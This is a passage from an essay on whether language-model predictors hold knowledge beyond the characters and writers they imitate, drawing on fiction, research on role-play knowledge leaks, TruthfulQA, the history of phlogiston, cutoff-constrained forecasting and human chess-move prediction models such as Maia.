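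Sometimes an author does decide but keeps the decision private. In Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, a governess reports seeing the ghosts of two dead servants. At one point the housekeeper stands next to her and sees nothing. Readers have long argued about whether the ghosts are real or imagined by the governess, and the story doesn't settle it.

Suppose James had decided whether the ghosts were real and told nobody. His decision would have affected many small choices in the story, such as what the housekeeper sees and which questions the children avoid. A predictor that inferred the decision from these choices could use it to predict later ones, and would then contain information that nobody had written down. This contradicts the sceptic's second premise, that somebody wrote down whatever the character doesn't know. The first premise, that somebody knows it, still holds because James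 knew. The predictor could contain more information about the ghosts than any reader has, but no more than James had, and if he never decided, there would be no decision to infer.

### The detective novel without its last word

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, uses a detective novel to argue that good prediction requires understanding. In *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, a 2022 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he imagines that a model has read a mystery up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the criminal, and must predict the name. A very good predictor might narrow it down to two or three choices, as people can if they read closely and think hard. Sutskever concludes that such a model would have understood something significant about the novel. He adds that "understanding" is a vague notion, but anyone can measure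 how well a model predicts a word.

Sutskever repeated the example in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he used it to explain why predicting words more accurately should bring more understanding. Huang said that working out the murderer's name from everyone's strengths, weaknesses and intentions must take a fair amount of reasoning. Sutskever said that GPT-4's reasoning was not yet as good as some of its other abilities.

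Suppose the novel has six suspects. A predictor that can't tell them apart gives each one a probability of 1/6 and has a loss of 2.58 bits on the murderer's name. Narrowing the list to three equally likely suspects lowers the loss to 1.58 bits, and narrowing it to two lowers it to 1 bit. The author's loss would be zero. She may have chosen the murderer in a minute, before writing anything, and then spent three hundred pages hiding her choice. The reader has to infer that choice from the pages that hide it, so predicting the name is much harder than writing it.

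Yudkowsky is right about this kind of difficulty, but in this example the predictor can only recover something the author already knew, however well it reasons. Sutskever doesn't claim otherwise, since he is arguing about understanding and uses human readers as evidence that the task is possible.

A predictor can guess the murderer's name in several ways. The clues may imply it, as when only one suspect could have known that the clock was slow. The genre also helps, because the murderer is seldom the first person the police arrest. If the author has written thirty other mysteries, the predictor might learn that she tends to make the murderer a doctor, even if she has never noticed this herself. She would still be the one who knows who did it in this book.

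A stranger case is an author who publishes a mystery in instalments and hasn't yet decided who the culprit is. A predictor with enough knowledge of her might work out from the first ten chapters whom she will choose, before she knows. As in Yudkowsky's example of the nonsense word, the useful knowledge is about the speaker. The predictor loses its advantage once she chooses, so she also knows the name by the time it is on the page.

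Charles Dickens died in 1870 with *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* half written. A model trained on the book incurs no loss for failing to predict the ending he intended, because training only scores predictions of text that exists. Famous finished mysteries are a poor test of whether a model can solve a mystery, because reviews and plot summaries name the murderer and the model may have memorized the name. A proper test would need a mystery that the model's training text doesn't discuss.

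### Models that know too much for their characters

Recent experiments show that language models make mistakes with stories like these, most often by having a character act on a fact that the model has but the character lacks.

In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 very short stories and asked what a character would do next. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus. The narrator mentions that Rufus has stopped deeper in the bushes, beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The model has to choose whether Mark will go to look for Rufus or call the emergency services. The correct answer is that he looks for Rufus, because he doesn't know about the injured person.

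A second task used 1,000 longer stories. In half of them, a character acts on something he couldn't have known. The task was to decide whether each story made sense. For both tasks, GPT-5 drafted the changes to stories from two websites, and human annotators checked the results and revised about 40% of them. The annotators removed phrases that openly said a character was unaware of something, so that the models had to infer this.

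| | Chose the right next action | Accepted a sound story | Caught a flawed story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 91% | 9% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 63% | 75% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 23% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 80% | 51% |
| People | 92% | 82% | 70% |

Guessing would score 50% in the first column. On the second task, GPT-4o accepted nearly everything and Gemini 3 Pro objected to nearly everything, so neither did much better than chance overall. Claude Opus 4.5 judged about 66% of the stories correctly, compared with about 76% for people. Letting models reason for longer brought no clear improvement.

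Yang and colleagues then told the models to pay attention to what each character knew. Average accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points on both tasks, and the best score for next actions reached 84%. The instruction added no facts about the stories. The models already had the information about Rufus and the injured person, and they did better when prompted to track which characters also had it.

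These figures call for some caution because newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, and the human results come from only two people, with 50 questions for each task. The conventions of fiction may also lead a model to the wrong answer. Narrators seldom mention a bleeding stranger for no reason, so a good predictor should expect Mark to find this one soon, even though he can't call for help yet.

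In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (October 2026), Zhang tested more recent models in a setting closer to predicting text in a character's voice. The model plays a character in a game and receives a description of the whole scene. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The character overhears them but doesn't know Spanish, and a companion asks what they said.

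Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang counted how often replies mentioned the object or place from their own scene, then subtracted how often they mentioned those from its twin. A model that was guessing would score about zero, because it would mention the twin's object or place just as often.

Eleven open-weight models scored 67 percentage points on average when the character didn't know the language, and 72 when the speech was in English but the scene data marked it as too faint for the character to hear. In one reply, the character claimed not to understand the speech but still gave its subject: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

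Zhang checked whether the models leaked the secret because they had misunderstood the scene, and found that they mostly had not. When asked to translate the foreign sentences, all eleven models got both hidden details right at least 85% of the time. Zhang also asked them, outside the role, whether the character could understand the speech. Ten of the eleven answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, and in the scenes where models got this right, they still leaked at a rate of 68 points. Misreading explains more of the leak for faint speech, because two of the models often missed that the character couldn't hear it.

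Zhang also ran a test much like Sean's story, in which the character chooses between two places to search. In the four open-weight models tested, changing the hidden fact from one place to the other moved the character's choice by 49 to 63 points. So the leak affects what characters do as well as what they say.

The strongest proprietary models mostly avoid the mistake. In the main tests, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never scored above 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 10. When the character could understand what was said, these models passed it on about 99% of the time, so their low scores weren't just the result of refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 points on the unknown-language test at its lowest reasoning setting and 3 at a high one. A predictor can therefore have access to a fact without making the character say it, though not always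 reliably. One open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data.

Zhang suggests that the habit may come from fiction, where authors translate foreign speech for the reader and report things that the characters missed. In support of this, asking models to write the line as the scene's author produced almost as much leaking as asking them to play the character. The explanation seems incomplete, though. Authors tell the reader what the Spanish means, but they don't usually let a character who speaks no Spanish repeat it. A model that predicted fiction well would have learned both habits. (All these models had also had further training after the prediction stage, so their replies are only indirect evidence of how well they predict novels.)

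The most effective remedy was to remove information. Zhang replaced each event the character couldn't perceive with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across speech, hidden actions and private messages, the open-weight models' average score fell from 61 points to zero, and their characters still reported what they were supposed to know.

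## Common misconceptions and outdated beliefs

Some people believe that you can stop a heart attack by coughing hard. Posts recommending this rarely include the correction, but medical pages elsewhere in the corpus do. Abandoned scientific theories are similar, since a chemist writing in 1770 couldn't mention oxygen but any modern textbook does. In these cases the truth appears in the training text, so the sceptic's first two premises hold. It is less obvious whether the truth helps the predictor.

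### Two ways to predict a believer

One way to predict the post is to learn that people who give advice about heart attacks sometimes recommend coughing. A predictor can learn this fact about speakers by counting how often they say it, as it could with the quiz contestants who say "Sydney".

The other way is for the predictor to represent the facts about heart attacks, estimate from the post how much medicine the writer knows, and work out what he is likely to get wrong.

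The effect of coughing on a heart attack is the same in every text, so with enough examples of each kind of speaker, counting what each kind says works as well as any other method. Knowing the truth helps when examples are scarce. Suppose a quiz contestant gets about 70% of questions right, and the next question has four options and the predictor has never seen anyone answer it. If the predictor has the right answer, it can put 70% on that option and 10% on each of the others, for an average loss of 1.36 bits (assuming that wrong answers spread evenly). Without the right answer, it has to put 25% on each option and loses 2 bits. Once it has seen a few thousand similar contestants answer the question, it can get the 70% and 10% figures without learning which option is correct.

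So repeated slogans favour counting, and unfamiliar questions favour knowing the truth.

### What happened to TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of whether language models repeat slogans, is now mostly of historical interest. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. It tests for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. For example, GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack.

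The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for one person with internet access. In compiling about half of the questions, the researchers had discarded any that GPT-3 consistently got right, which lowered its score. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues had expected this because a larger model learns more accurately how often statements appear in its training text, including superstitions.

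The trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the test's makers, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. Further training after the prediction stage explains part of this, but scores also seem to rise with size among recent models trained only to predict text. One explanation is that these models have learned to distinguish texts that contain superstitions from texts that correct them, so they predict a true answer after a quiz question.

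The evidence for that explanation is weak, though. The TruthfulQA questions have been online since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. The multiple-choice version was also flawed. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. The makers then released a version with two options per question. *Judging by the cover* reports that six surface features, such as an answer's length and how much it hedges, still help separate true answers from false ones in that version.

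### Phlogiston

For much of the eighteenth century, many chemists thought that burnable things contain a substance called phlogiston and release it as they burn. On this theory, a candle under a glass jar goes out because the air can hold only so much phlogiston. The theory also held that a metal loses its phlogiston when it burns to a powder, called a calx, and that heating the calx with charcoal puts the phlogiston back. Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning things combine with part of the air, which he named oxygen.

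A predictor can learn a stock definition of phlogiston by repetition, but it can't learn new applications of the theory that way. In 1774, Joseph Priestley heated the calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned very brightly. He came to believe that the gas was air with little phlogiston in it, so it could absorb a great deal, and he called it dephlogisticated air. Suppose a chemist who accepts this is about to put a mouse in a jar of the gas. He also believes that breathing releases phlogiston, so he should expect the mouse to survive longer than it would in ordinary air. The wrong theory is enough to predict what he expects and the reason he will give for it.

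A predictor could use modern chemistry to work out what a phlogiston chemist would expect. It could infer that a mouse lives longer in oxygen, then translate this into the chemist's terms by calling oxygen "dephlogisticated air". This would let it reuse what it had learned from textbooks, but it would still need the phlogiston theory to predict the chemist's explanation.

The truth matters more when the chemist reports a result that contradicts his theory. When 100 grains of tin burn completely, they leave about 127 grains of calx, because the tin combines with oxygen. According to the phlogiston theory, tin loses phlogiston when it burns, so the calx should presumably weigh less than the tin, and a predictor with only that theory would predict a number below 100. A predictor that also had modern chemistry could predict the right number and that the chemist would explain it away, as some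 did by suggesting that phlogiston had negative weight. The chemist can write down 127 without understanding it because he reads it off a balance. The predictor can calculate it from atomic weights that are now in any chemistry textbook, so it still doesn't need a truth that nobody has written down.

### Wrong answers and wrong methods

A predictor can apply a wrong theory to new cases only if it has learned how the theory works, and examples of the theory's conclusions may not be enough to teach it that. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* using algebra mistakes, which are systematic in the same way as faulty subtraction. For instance, given 5x = 3(x + 4), some pupils multiply only the first term in the bracket, so they write 5x = 3x + 4 and get x = 2 instead of 6.

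The researchers first trained three small models to solve such equations correctly, then trained them on computer-generated solutions that contained a particular mistake. When the solutions showed every step, the models could learn to reproduce a mistake more than 90% of the time. When the solutions gave only the wrong final answer, such as "x = 2", which doesn't show where the pupil went wrong, the rate stayed below 30% even after 1,600 examples and was below 1% for several of the mistakes.

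To predict what a believer will say about something new, a model may need training text in which believers explain their views. Old treatises and long forum arguments contain such explanations, while slogans and lists of quiz answers mostly don't.

The same experiments provide evidence on whether learning an error damages knowledge of the truth. Models trained on a single mistake also got worse at problems that a pupil with that misconception would have got right. Adding as little as one correct example for every four mistaken ones was often enough to prevent this. Models trained on ten mistakes at once didn't need the correct examples, and their accuracy rose from 93% to 98% when they were solving problems normally. Liu and colleagues suggest that contrasting several kinds of error helped the models recognise correct reasoning. Text written by people is more like this second kind of training,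 since it contains many errors and a lot of correct work. But these were small models learning from artificial examples, so the comparison with ordinary training on text is rough.

Some evidence also suggests that models use the right answer to produce a wrong one. In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) had two models write wrong options for multiple-choice maths questions and analysed 240 samples of the models' written reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 worked through a full solution before proposing any wrong options in 92.5% of its samples, and GLM-4.7 did so in 97.8%. In roughly three quarters of those cases, the model then changed a particular step to introduce an error. Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 the right answer in advance raised the share of its options that matched human-written ones from 52% to 56%.

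This looks like the second way of predicting a believer, starting from the truth and departing from it. But the task encourages this, because a model has to work out the right answer to make sure that an option is wrong. A predictor of forum posts has no such reason to solve the problem first. When Zengaffinen and colleagues described a pupil's error to DeepSeek-V3.2 and had it answer as that pupil, 92% of its answers were consistent with the error.

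### A diary from July 1914

The sceptic's reply should be strongest for people who could not foresee what happened, because later writers have described it in detail.

A hypothetical London solicitor writes in his diary on 14 July 1914 about the heat, the quarrel over Irish Home Rule, and the rooms he has booked in the Black Forest for August. About two weeks earlier, an assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne. Britain will declare war on Germany on 4 August.

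Knowing that war broke out in August hardly helps to predict the solicitor's July entry. He had only the newspapers and conversations of the time to go on, and if a predictor knows what was in those, later events add nothing. If it doesn't, knowing about the war could help a little, because a war in August suggests some tension in July. But a predictor that relied too much on this would expect the solicitor to be worried when he was looking forward to his holiday.

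Knowing that war broke out in August 1914 is more useful for predicting which of that year's diary entries were later published. Most diaries from 1914 never were. After the war, editors and historians chose what to publish and quote, and an entry about a holiday in Germany was more likely to interest them than one about a visit to the dentist. Many people who have never read Franz Kafka's diaries know his entry for 2 August 1914, which notes that Germany has declared war on Russia and that he went swimming in the afternoon.

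Suppose one diary entry in fifty from July 1914 mentions plans that the war would ruin, and editors are ten times as likely to quote such an entry as any other. About 17% of the quoted entries will then mention such plans. A predictor that assigned a 2% probability to such a mention would have an average loss 0.32 bits higher than necessary on whether a quoted entry contains one. It could learn the 17% figure by counting mentions in enough collections of wartime diaries. Knowing that war broke out in August would let it predict the bias sooner and help it guess which plans editors find interesting.

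In this example, the truth affects the text because the editor knew it when choosing among words the solicitor had already written. A novelist who knows the ending does something similar when she makes up a character's words.

### Prompts that impose a knowledge cutoff

A model has to leave out what it knows about August to predict the solicitor's original diary. Researchers have tested something similar by instructing models to answer as if they knew nothing from after a certain date.

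*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used several kinds of question. Some asked directly about a later event, and others asked about something the event had affected without mentioning the event itself. Asking someone in July 1914 whether the solicitor would get to the Black Forest would be a question of the second kind, since a model that answers "no" has used the war without naming it. For these two kinds, the researchers kept only the questions that all three of their models answered correctly with no cutoff, so a failure couldn't come from missing knowledge.

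The indirect questions were harder. This table gives the percentage that each model answered correctly for the imposed date.

| | Basic instruction | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 25% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 61% | 70% |

The recall steps are two short sentences that the model writes before answering. The first restates the model's cutoff date, and the second lists relevant facts available by then, with their years. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o's score in half. Asai and colleagues suspect that such reasoning leads a model to bring up later events, which then influence the answer.

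They also asked whether 900 named historical events had ever occurred, with the cutoff set between zero and nine years before each event. Llama 3.3 could date all of these events correctly. It gave the answer appropriate to the cutoff 72% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% of the time with both recall steps. All three models are from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In forecasting tests, models told to ignore later knowledge still use some of it, though this is harder to see. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. About 200 of the questions were settled before any model's training data ended, and about 275 were settled after every model's had ended. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both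 groups equally well. Without it, they did much better on the older questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. It removed the most for business questions (91%) and the least for politics and geopolitics (33%). Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, knowledge of the outbreak of a world war would be among the hardest to suppress.

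The leak rarely showed in the models' written reasoning. Among models trained to reason at length, almost 99% of the reasoning samples did not mention anything after the cutoff, yet these models kept a larger advantage on the older questions than other models did.

The newer questions might have been harder, so the researchers compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024, which DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered and GPT-5.1's, by its stated cutoff, did not. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose outcomes neither model could have seen in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that stated cutoff dates are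 unreliable and that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its own. Any such extra knowledge would have helped GPT-5.1 here and made the leak look smaller than it was.

### Simulating people who know less

Leaving out one date is simpler than leaving out everything that a twelve-year-old or a poorly educated adult wouldn't know. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a model that has had only the prediction stage of training as a mixture of speakers. In their formula, the probability of an utterance u in a context c is

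p(u|c) = ∫ p(u|c,z) p(z|c) dz

where z is the state of a possible speaker, including his beliefs and goals. The model in effect considers each speaker who might be talking, predicts what that speaker would say, and weights the prediction by how likely he is given the context. In their experiments, models of this kind generally matched human conversation better than versions that had gone on to further training as assistants.

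Both kinds of model struggle to "unknow" things, though. Kang and colleagues write that models trained only on prediction reproduce many typical human errors, including wrong facts and methods, but usually less often than real people do. This comes from their discussion of unsolved problems, not from the paper's measurements.

If language models do make simulated people too knowledgeable, either the models are predicting badly or the corpus doesn't represent people in general. Suppose 40% of the texts by a certain group contain an error and the model gives the error a probability of 25%. Its average loss is then 0.078 bits higher than the minimum, and training should push the probability towards 40%. But people who know little about a subject may also write about it less, so the error could be rarer in the corpus than in the population. A model that matched the corpus perfectly would then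 still make its simulated people too knowledgeable.

Models can do much better when the prompt describes the error. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, gave 13 models a description of a beginner's misconception and asked them to answer a question as someone who held it. In one question, a program checks whether a list has anything in it and whether its first item is 1. The list is empty, so Python skips the second check. A beginner who thinks Python always makes both checks will expect an error, because there is no first item.

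Claude Opus 5 gave the beginner's answer to 96.7% of the 60 questions and GPT-5.6 Sol to 95%. Qwen3-coder, which had extra training on code, did so for only 45% and answered most of the rest correctly. A general version of about the same size gave the beginner's answer to 87%. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-coder would start from the misconception and then switch to solving the problem. Yeltekin attributes this to training on large amounts of correct code. However, in the smallest pair of models, the coding version followed the misconception more often than the general one.

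These scores may overstate how well the best models can simulate a pupil, since the prompt specified what the pupil got wrong. If a prompt says only that the pupil is weak at programming, the model has to decide which facts he lacks. *StudentSim* (2026) summarises earlier work on a "competence paradox", in which a capable model playing a partly informed learner writes fluently but slips back into its own reasoning and helpfulness. Other studies it cites found that simulated students differ from real ones in how many problems they solve and what kinds of mistakes they make. For this reason, *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes specifying in advance a simulated learner's misconceptions and the concepts and strategies he may use.

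### Corrections from many people

These leaks are failures of prediction, but they show that the models have the knowledge they were supposed to leave out. In each case, somebody had already written that knowledge down, so the sceptic is right that predicting popular misconceptions and abandoned theories doesn't require truths that nobody knows.

These corrections come from different people, though. A cardiologist can correct the advice about coughing, a chemist can explain the weight of the calx, and a historian can say what happened to holidays in the Black Forest. A model that contains all three corrections, and thousands more, has a wider range of knowledge than any one of these people, though not more than all of them together. It may not have needed the corrections to predict the believers, whose slogans it could have learned by counting how often they appear. But it also had to learn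 to predict the cardiologist, the chemist and the historian, because they wrote parts of the corpus too.

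## Blunders in chess

In chess, often nobody knows enough to correct a player's mistake. The rules determine whether each position is won, lost or drawn with best play, but for most positions neither people nor computers can finish the calculation. People still play these positions, and databases hold billions of their games. If knowing the truth about a position helps to predict what people do in it, then training on their games rewards knowledge that may go beyond any player's. That would cast doubt on the sceptic's first premise, that somebody knows whatever the character lacks.

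Three claims are easily confused: that knowing the truth helps to predict blunders, that a model trained to predict players has learned the truth, and that someone can make such a model play better than the players it learned from. Each could be true without the others. You could predict blunders by looking up the answers in a book without learning any of them, and a model could outplay the players it learned from just by always choosing the most popular move.

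### Endgame tablebases

A tablebase lists every chess position with only a few pieces left, along with its result under best play. Programmers build it backwards from the end of the game. A position is lost if the player to move has been checkmated. It is won if he can move to a position that is lost for his opponent, and lost if all his moves lead to positions that are won for his opponent. These steps are repeated until no more positions can be labelled, and the remaining positions are draws. A tablebase is therefore exact, whereas an ordinary chess program such as Stockfish searches some moves ahead and estimates who is better.

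Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, 2016) used a tablebase for positions with up to six pieces, including the kings, which let them define a blunder precisely as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They took about 200 million games from an online chess server for amateurs and about a million from international tournaments. After excluding lost positions, where no move can be a blunder, they had 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by the tournament players, whom they call grandmasters.

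They measured a position's difficulty by its "blunder potential", the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 15 of them throw away the win, the blunder potential is 0.75. This is also the chance that someone choosing a move at random would blunder.

Blunder potential had a larger effect than skill. Among the amateurs, raising it by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points did. (Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 600-point advantage should score about 97% of the points.) Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

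Anderson and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict whether an amateur would blunder. Half of the test cases were blunders, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the classifier had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time left on the player's clock | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of the position's difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time left | 75% |

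Skill does matter when the position is held fixed. In 25 positions that came up very often, ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy on average. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, even in the same position. Presumably they took longer because they didn't know what to do.

### What the tablebase adds to a prediction

The 73% doesn't yet show that the truth helps predict what people play, because whether a move is a blunder depends on the truth as well as on the player. If a player chose his moves by rolling dice, blunder potential would be exactly his chance of blundering, so it would predict his blunders well. But by the condition given earlier, the truth would not help predict which move he makes, because his moves would not vary with it.

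Real players' moves do vary with the truth, since they blunder far less often than dice would. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple formula roughly fits the data. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. In a position with n legal moves, of which b are blunders, the chance of a blunder is then

b / (c(n − b) + b)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the grandmasters. In a position where half the moves are blunders, these values give amateurs a 6% chance of blundering and grandmasters a 1% chance.

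The formula gives the value of the truth in bits. Take a position with 20 legal moves, ten of them blunders. A predictor that has only the list of legal moves gives each a probability of 1/20, for a loss of 4.32 bits. A predictor that also has the tablebase can assign a total probability of 15/16 to the amateur's ten sound moves and 1/16 to the ten blunders, which lowers its average loss to 3.66 bits. Having the tablebase reduces the loss by 0.66 bits for the amateur, 0.92 for the grandmaster and nothing for the player with the dice.

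In this example, though, the whole saving comes from the moves that the amateur gets right. When he blunders, the predictor with the tablebase has given his move a probability of only 1/160, so its loss on that move is 3 bits higher than it would have been without the tablebase. To predict which blunder he will make, it also needs to know which bad moves look good. Anderson and colleagues looked for signs of this in the opponent's possible replies. If most replies to a blunder are themselves mistakes, the blunder may be hard to recognise. When most replies were mistakes, players blundered more often in positions with only one sound move, but less often in positions with only one blunder. The researchers had no explanation for the difference.

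The figures in bits also overstate what the tablebase adds, because a predictor that has the board can work out some of the truth itself. With unlimited calculation it could work out all of it, as with the subtraction problem 52 − 37. The best evidence of how much the extra calculation helps is a quiz that the researchers posted on two chess forums. Each question showed two positions, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which one White had blundered. The 720 participants were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the model, which got most of its accuracy from blunder potential. The model had only summary numbers instead of the positions themselves, but those numbers came from a calculation that the participants could not do in their heads.

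This comparison isn't entirely fair to the people, who hadn't studied thousands of blunders first. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves from all stages of the game. It did about as well as the people, though on a somewhat different task. It predicted blunders with 67.7% accuracy from the board alone, and with 71.7% when it also had the players' ratings, the time left and a chess program's evaluation of the position. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluation.

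Together these results support the claim that the truth about a position helps to predict blunders, even when it goes beyond what the player could work out. But it helps only if it affects what people do. Suppose a tablebase shows a win that takes 200 perfect moves and that every player would mistake for a draw. If the winning moves look no different from the others to anyone, knowing which they are won't help to predict the next move. It does help to know about something players partly see, such as a threat that a master notices nine times in ten and a beginner one time in three.

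The researchers also gave the classifiers the tablebase's results. A model trained only on people's moves would have to work out these results itself, and their usefulness doesn't show that it does.

### Predicting the moves of players at a given rating

In the same 2020 paper, McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human moves. Each network trained on 12 million games from the website Lichess, played by people in one narrow rating band. The nine bands range from 1100 to 1900.

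They first tested whether ordinary chess programs could predict human moves. Stockfish's preferred move matched the human move between 33% and 41% of the time. Many websites weaken Stockfish for human opponents by limiting how far it looks ahead, but the strongest versions were the best predictors of players at almost every level. This fits the example with 20 moves, since even weak players find the right move fairly often. The mistakes that weakened versions make also differ from the ones people make.

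The best Maia network correctly predicted 52.9% of people's moves, so information about people's habits helped more with this task than great skill at chess. Adding a search through possible continuations lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with a single model, *Maia-2*, that takes both players' ratings as input. In a random sample of positions, they checked whether the probability of the correct move rose steadily as they raised the rating. It did in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and in 1% for the separate networks, which might predict that a player would find the correct move at one rating and miss it at the next rating up.

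*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, Maia-3, and compares it with other models on 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess.

| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia (the network nearest to the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, an older general-purpose language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
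| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

*Matilda* (2026), a paper on a related system, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves as of June. *Otter* (2026), which came out in August, reports 55.23% accuracy for a model that also uses the clock and the course of the game, compared with the 53.25% that Maia-2 scored on its own test. The test games differ, so the figure doesn't show whether Otter is more accurate than Maia-3.

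Much of the recent progress seems to come from information about the players rather than about chess. The current position contains nearly everything needed to find the best move, so earlier moves matter mainly for what they reveal about the player. Tang and colleagues left the game history out of Maia-2 because they believed its effect was small. Monroe and colleagues found that including the previous seven positions improved Maia-3 substantially. A version of *Otter* given only the current position scored 47.61%, more than seven points below the full model.

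No model will get close to 100% accuracy because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, the same amateur won't always choose the same move in the same position. Accuracy also counts only the move the model rates most probable, so it misses improvements in the other probabilities, which log loss would reward.

### Whether a model of weak players contains the better move

When Maia-2 predicts that a weak player will blunder, the model might represent the better move but give it a low probability, or it might represent only the habits of players at that rating. To find out which, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined Maia-2's internals in *Playing Dumb*. They collected 1.15 million positions in which the model's top choice is a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at some higher setting. For each position, only the rating setting changes.

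They trained a probe for each of 172 simple facts about a position, such as whether a knight is attacking two more valuable pieces at once, or whether a piece on a certain square has more attackers than defenders. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the fact from the model's internal numbers. The probes were right about 96% of the time, with almost no difference between rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still right about 93% of the time at the lowest. So when the model predicts that a beginner will leave a rook undefended, its internal numbers usually still encode that the rook is under attack.

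A model can represent a fact without using it to choose a move, so the researchers tested whether they could get better moves from the model at low rating settings. They retrained only its last layer, which turns the internal numbers into move probabilities. This raised the share of test positions where the model chose the best move at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share was still 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on the highest rating setting. In a separate test, they amplified internal features associated with the relevant facts, without any retraining. This raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for amplifying random features.

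This is fairly direct evidence that a predictor can contain information its character misses. But the 82.8% may overstate how much information about the best move the original model already contained. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate layer for each fact, using only positions in which the best move deals with that fact. If the fact is that an enemy piece on e5 is poorly defended, a layer trained only on such positions may learn to favour capturing on e5, which makes the best move much easier to find. Consistent with this, a layer trained for one fact usually did worse than the original model on positions about other facts.

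The 172 facts also describe only the current board. They don't include whether a sacrifice works five moves later, which is closer to what a tablebase calculates. Tang and colleagues had earlier reported that Maia-2's internal estimate of who is winning changes with the rating setting, so a low setting may affect how the model evaluates a position without affecting its representation of the simpler facts.

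The experiment's most important limit is its choice of positions. In every one, Maia-2 already finds the best move at a higher setting, and the highest setting covers players rated 2000 and above. The model was trained on these players' games too, so the better move was stated in the corpus, or at least typical of the moves that stronger players make, just as the correct advice about heart attacks was available from cardiologists. The experiment shows that the model contains more than a beginner knows about these positions, but it can't show that the model contains anything strong players don't know.

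### Playing better than every player in the training games

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models on Lichess games from 2023. They used only games by players rated up to 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. Excluding stronger players let them test what weak players' games can teach by themselves. The models learned to predict the next character in plain-text records of the games, without a picture of the board or a statement of the rules.

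How well such a model plays depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how the program chooses moves from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program draws moves in proportion to their probabilities, so a move with a 30% probability comes up 30% of the time. As the temperature falls towards zero, the program chooses the most probable move more and more often.

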